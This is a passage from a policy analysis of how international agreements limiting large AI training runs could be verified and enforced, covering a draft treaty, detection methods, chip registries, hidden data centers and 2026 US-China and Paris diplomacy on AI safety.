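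The proposal that deals most explicitly with states as violators is a draft treaty of November 2025 by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. It would ban governments and companies from conducting training runs above 10²⁴ operations and move clusters of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent into monitored sites. If there is credible evidence that a state, member or not, is developing superintelligence, members could respond with trade restrictions and asset freezes and, as a last resort, with sabotage or force. The draft is the only one of these proposals to set out plainly what happens when persuasion fails. Scher and colleagues accept a risk of war between nuclear powers, but a government might ignore a breach rather than run that risk.

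The most detailed work on detection is a 2025 report for RAND by Baker, Kulp and colleagues. They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programs for whistleblowers. If each had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, the six together would catch 98 percent of violations. But a state could make them all fail together, because one security service can guard the building, watch the staff and tamper with the devices. If there were a 20 percent chance of one deception defeating all six, the share caught would fall to 79 percent. The report leaves open what happens after detection.

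Ansari's review found that the technology most needed for treaties is the least ready. He therefore recommends starting with national regulation, then bilateral agreements, and finally a treaty with its own inspectors. He says that nuclear agreements developed in a similar order, from Soviet-American deals to the NPT, but the NPT came four years before the first Soviet-American limits on arsenals. Governments do not have to perfect a bilateral deal before negotiating a wider one.

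Ansari also discusses a model that needs no treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments, reviews its members' laws against money laundering and publishes a "grey list" that makes banks warier of the countries on it. The United Arab Emirates and Turkey both tightened enforcement to get off the list. The group has never put the United States or China on it.

### The United States and China as hosts

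The NPT is a poor precedent for inspecting the United States and China, because it exempted them. Both let the IAEA inspect only the civilian sites they choose to offer. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent, since it sets the same rules for all its members. Both countries admit its inspectors to chemical plants, including privately owned ones.

The convention also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. No country has done so in nearly 30 years. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Such an exception would be serious in a compute agreement, because the Pentagon could run a prohibited job in a classified part of an Amazon data center in Virginia and the president could then keep the inspectors out. China could do the same under its state secrets laws at a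 site that China Telecom runs for the army.

Separating owner from regulator would mean different things in the two countries. The Chinese state owns China Telecom through one agency and regulates AI through others, but the Communist Party appoints the leaders of all of them. The US government does not own Amazon, but it is a large customer, protects the company abroad and would be slow to punish work it had requested. An American regulator could at least answer to Congress and the courts, and American reporters and employees can publicize a breach at less risk than Chinese ones. Outsiders would therefore be more likely to learn of an American violation than a Chinese one, so China would gain more from American openness than the United States would from China's. American negotiators would probably ask for more inspections in return.

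Neither the United States nor China has a reassuring record of complying with adverse international rulings. After losing the Nicaragua case in 1986, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China rejected a tribunal's 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. The United States can also abandon agreements soon after making them, as President Trump did in his first term when he left the Iran nuclear deal. He also left a missile treaty with Russia during that term.

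A chip embargo is a weak threat against either China or the United States. China increasingly makes its own chips, and Taiwan and South Korea are very unlikely to cut off the United States. Each country would be more deterred by the prospect that the other would stop complying too.

### Mutual exposure and hidden data centers

The United States and the Soviet Union relied on reciprocal inspections in their 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles fired from land. American inspectors lived outside a missile factory in Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors outside one in Utah, and either government could have expelled the other's team if it lost access itself. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019.

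The same incentive can be put as a rule. Suppose a country gains *B* a year by cheating, and each year has a chance *q* of being caught. On average it cheats for 1/*q* years. The rival then abandons the agreement, and both lose *C* a year for *N* years. Leaving aside that people care less about distant losses, complying is the better choice when:

*C* × *N* > *B* / *q*

Suppose a country gains 10 a year from cheating but would lose 5 a year for ten years in an unrestrained race, a total of 50. It should comply if its yearly chance of being caught is above 20 percent. Inspectors and large, visible data centers both raise that chance. Each side could also stop respecting the other's data centers.

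The rule fails if a secret training run could give one country a lasting lead, because retaliation after detection would come too late. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in 2025 that states would instead sabotage a rival's project before it finished, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing data centers. Sabotage needs no treaty, but a government acting on a mistaken suspicion could start a war over an ordinary data center. Inspections would make such mistakes less likely.

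Secret facilities are the greatest threat to any of these arrangements. At the power use assumed earlier for a military run, 100,000 H100s would draw about 125 megawatts, and the power lines and heat would be hard to hide. But a site with 2,000 H100s, drawing 2.5 megawatts, could finish a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days, and an existing military base could easily conceal a site that size. If the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, 250 H100s could achieve the same result in the same time two years later.

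Remote monitoring is of limited help at that size. Ansari cites tests in which software recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but the operators in those tests were cooperating. Nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work. A state could also spread a training run over many sites. Ansari mentions start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, small by current standards, on chips on different continents.

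Chip accounts would be a better safeguard, because a secret site would need chips missing from the country's declaration. Sastry and colleagues suggested an international registry of AI chips and who holds them. It would work well for chips made after it began, especially if inspectors watched the few factories that make them. For older chips, inspectors would not know the starting quantity, which was also their problem in North Korea. Smugglers have taken hundreds of thousands of chips into China, by some estimates, and Beijing has an interest in not revealing what Huawei has made. American records are better, but China would have to trust Nvidia's sales figures. If a country declared a million chips and was wrong by 1 percent, the 10,000 missing chips would be enough for five simultaneous runs of the kind just described.

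An agreement could prevent the largest violations without detecting every small one, much as nuclear safeguards aim to detect the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb rather than every missing gram. It would therefore be more useful for limiting the most advanced AI than for stopping an army from training a targeting model.

### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about inspecting each other's data centers. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. The talks left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

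Days later, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese statement refers to "AI" and the American one to "SI", short for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The channel resembles the telephone and teleprinter links that governments set up for nuclear crises. It can prevent a misunderstanding, but neither side has to let anyone check what it reports.

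Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that Bessent said afterward the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how this would work. Such a promise would be especially hard to verify, because inspectors would have to see inside military command systems.

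Neither country signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France published on November 9. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies and says the text remains open to others. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government posted the next day, lists nine governments, now including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. The Dutch version and the French text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include "verification" among the areas where the signers want immediate results, but the Canadian text omits the word from that passage.

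The signers promise to obey safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognize. Those authorities oversee compliance, with independent evaluation. For a state-run operator, that puts the government in charge of checking itself. The developers also promise to be able to shut down their models, including during training. Microsoft and OpenAI both signed, but the declaration does not cover what a company should do if its government orders it to continue a training run. More usefully, governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

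UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in September that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated and nobody could verify them (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). On November 23, at a summit in Barbados, he urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

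Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General told the Security Council that countries need common methods to verify risks and that the companies building AI must be held accountable. He did not propose a penalty for governments that break the rules. The United States and China could each veto such a penalty in the Council unless a treaty had already made it automatic.

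Participants at the Barbados summit also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. These pools might be a good place to try out inspections, because no single government would own one and the members could agree on accounts, inspectors and penalties before the first chips arrived.
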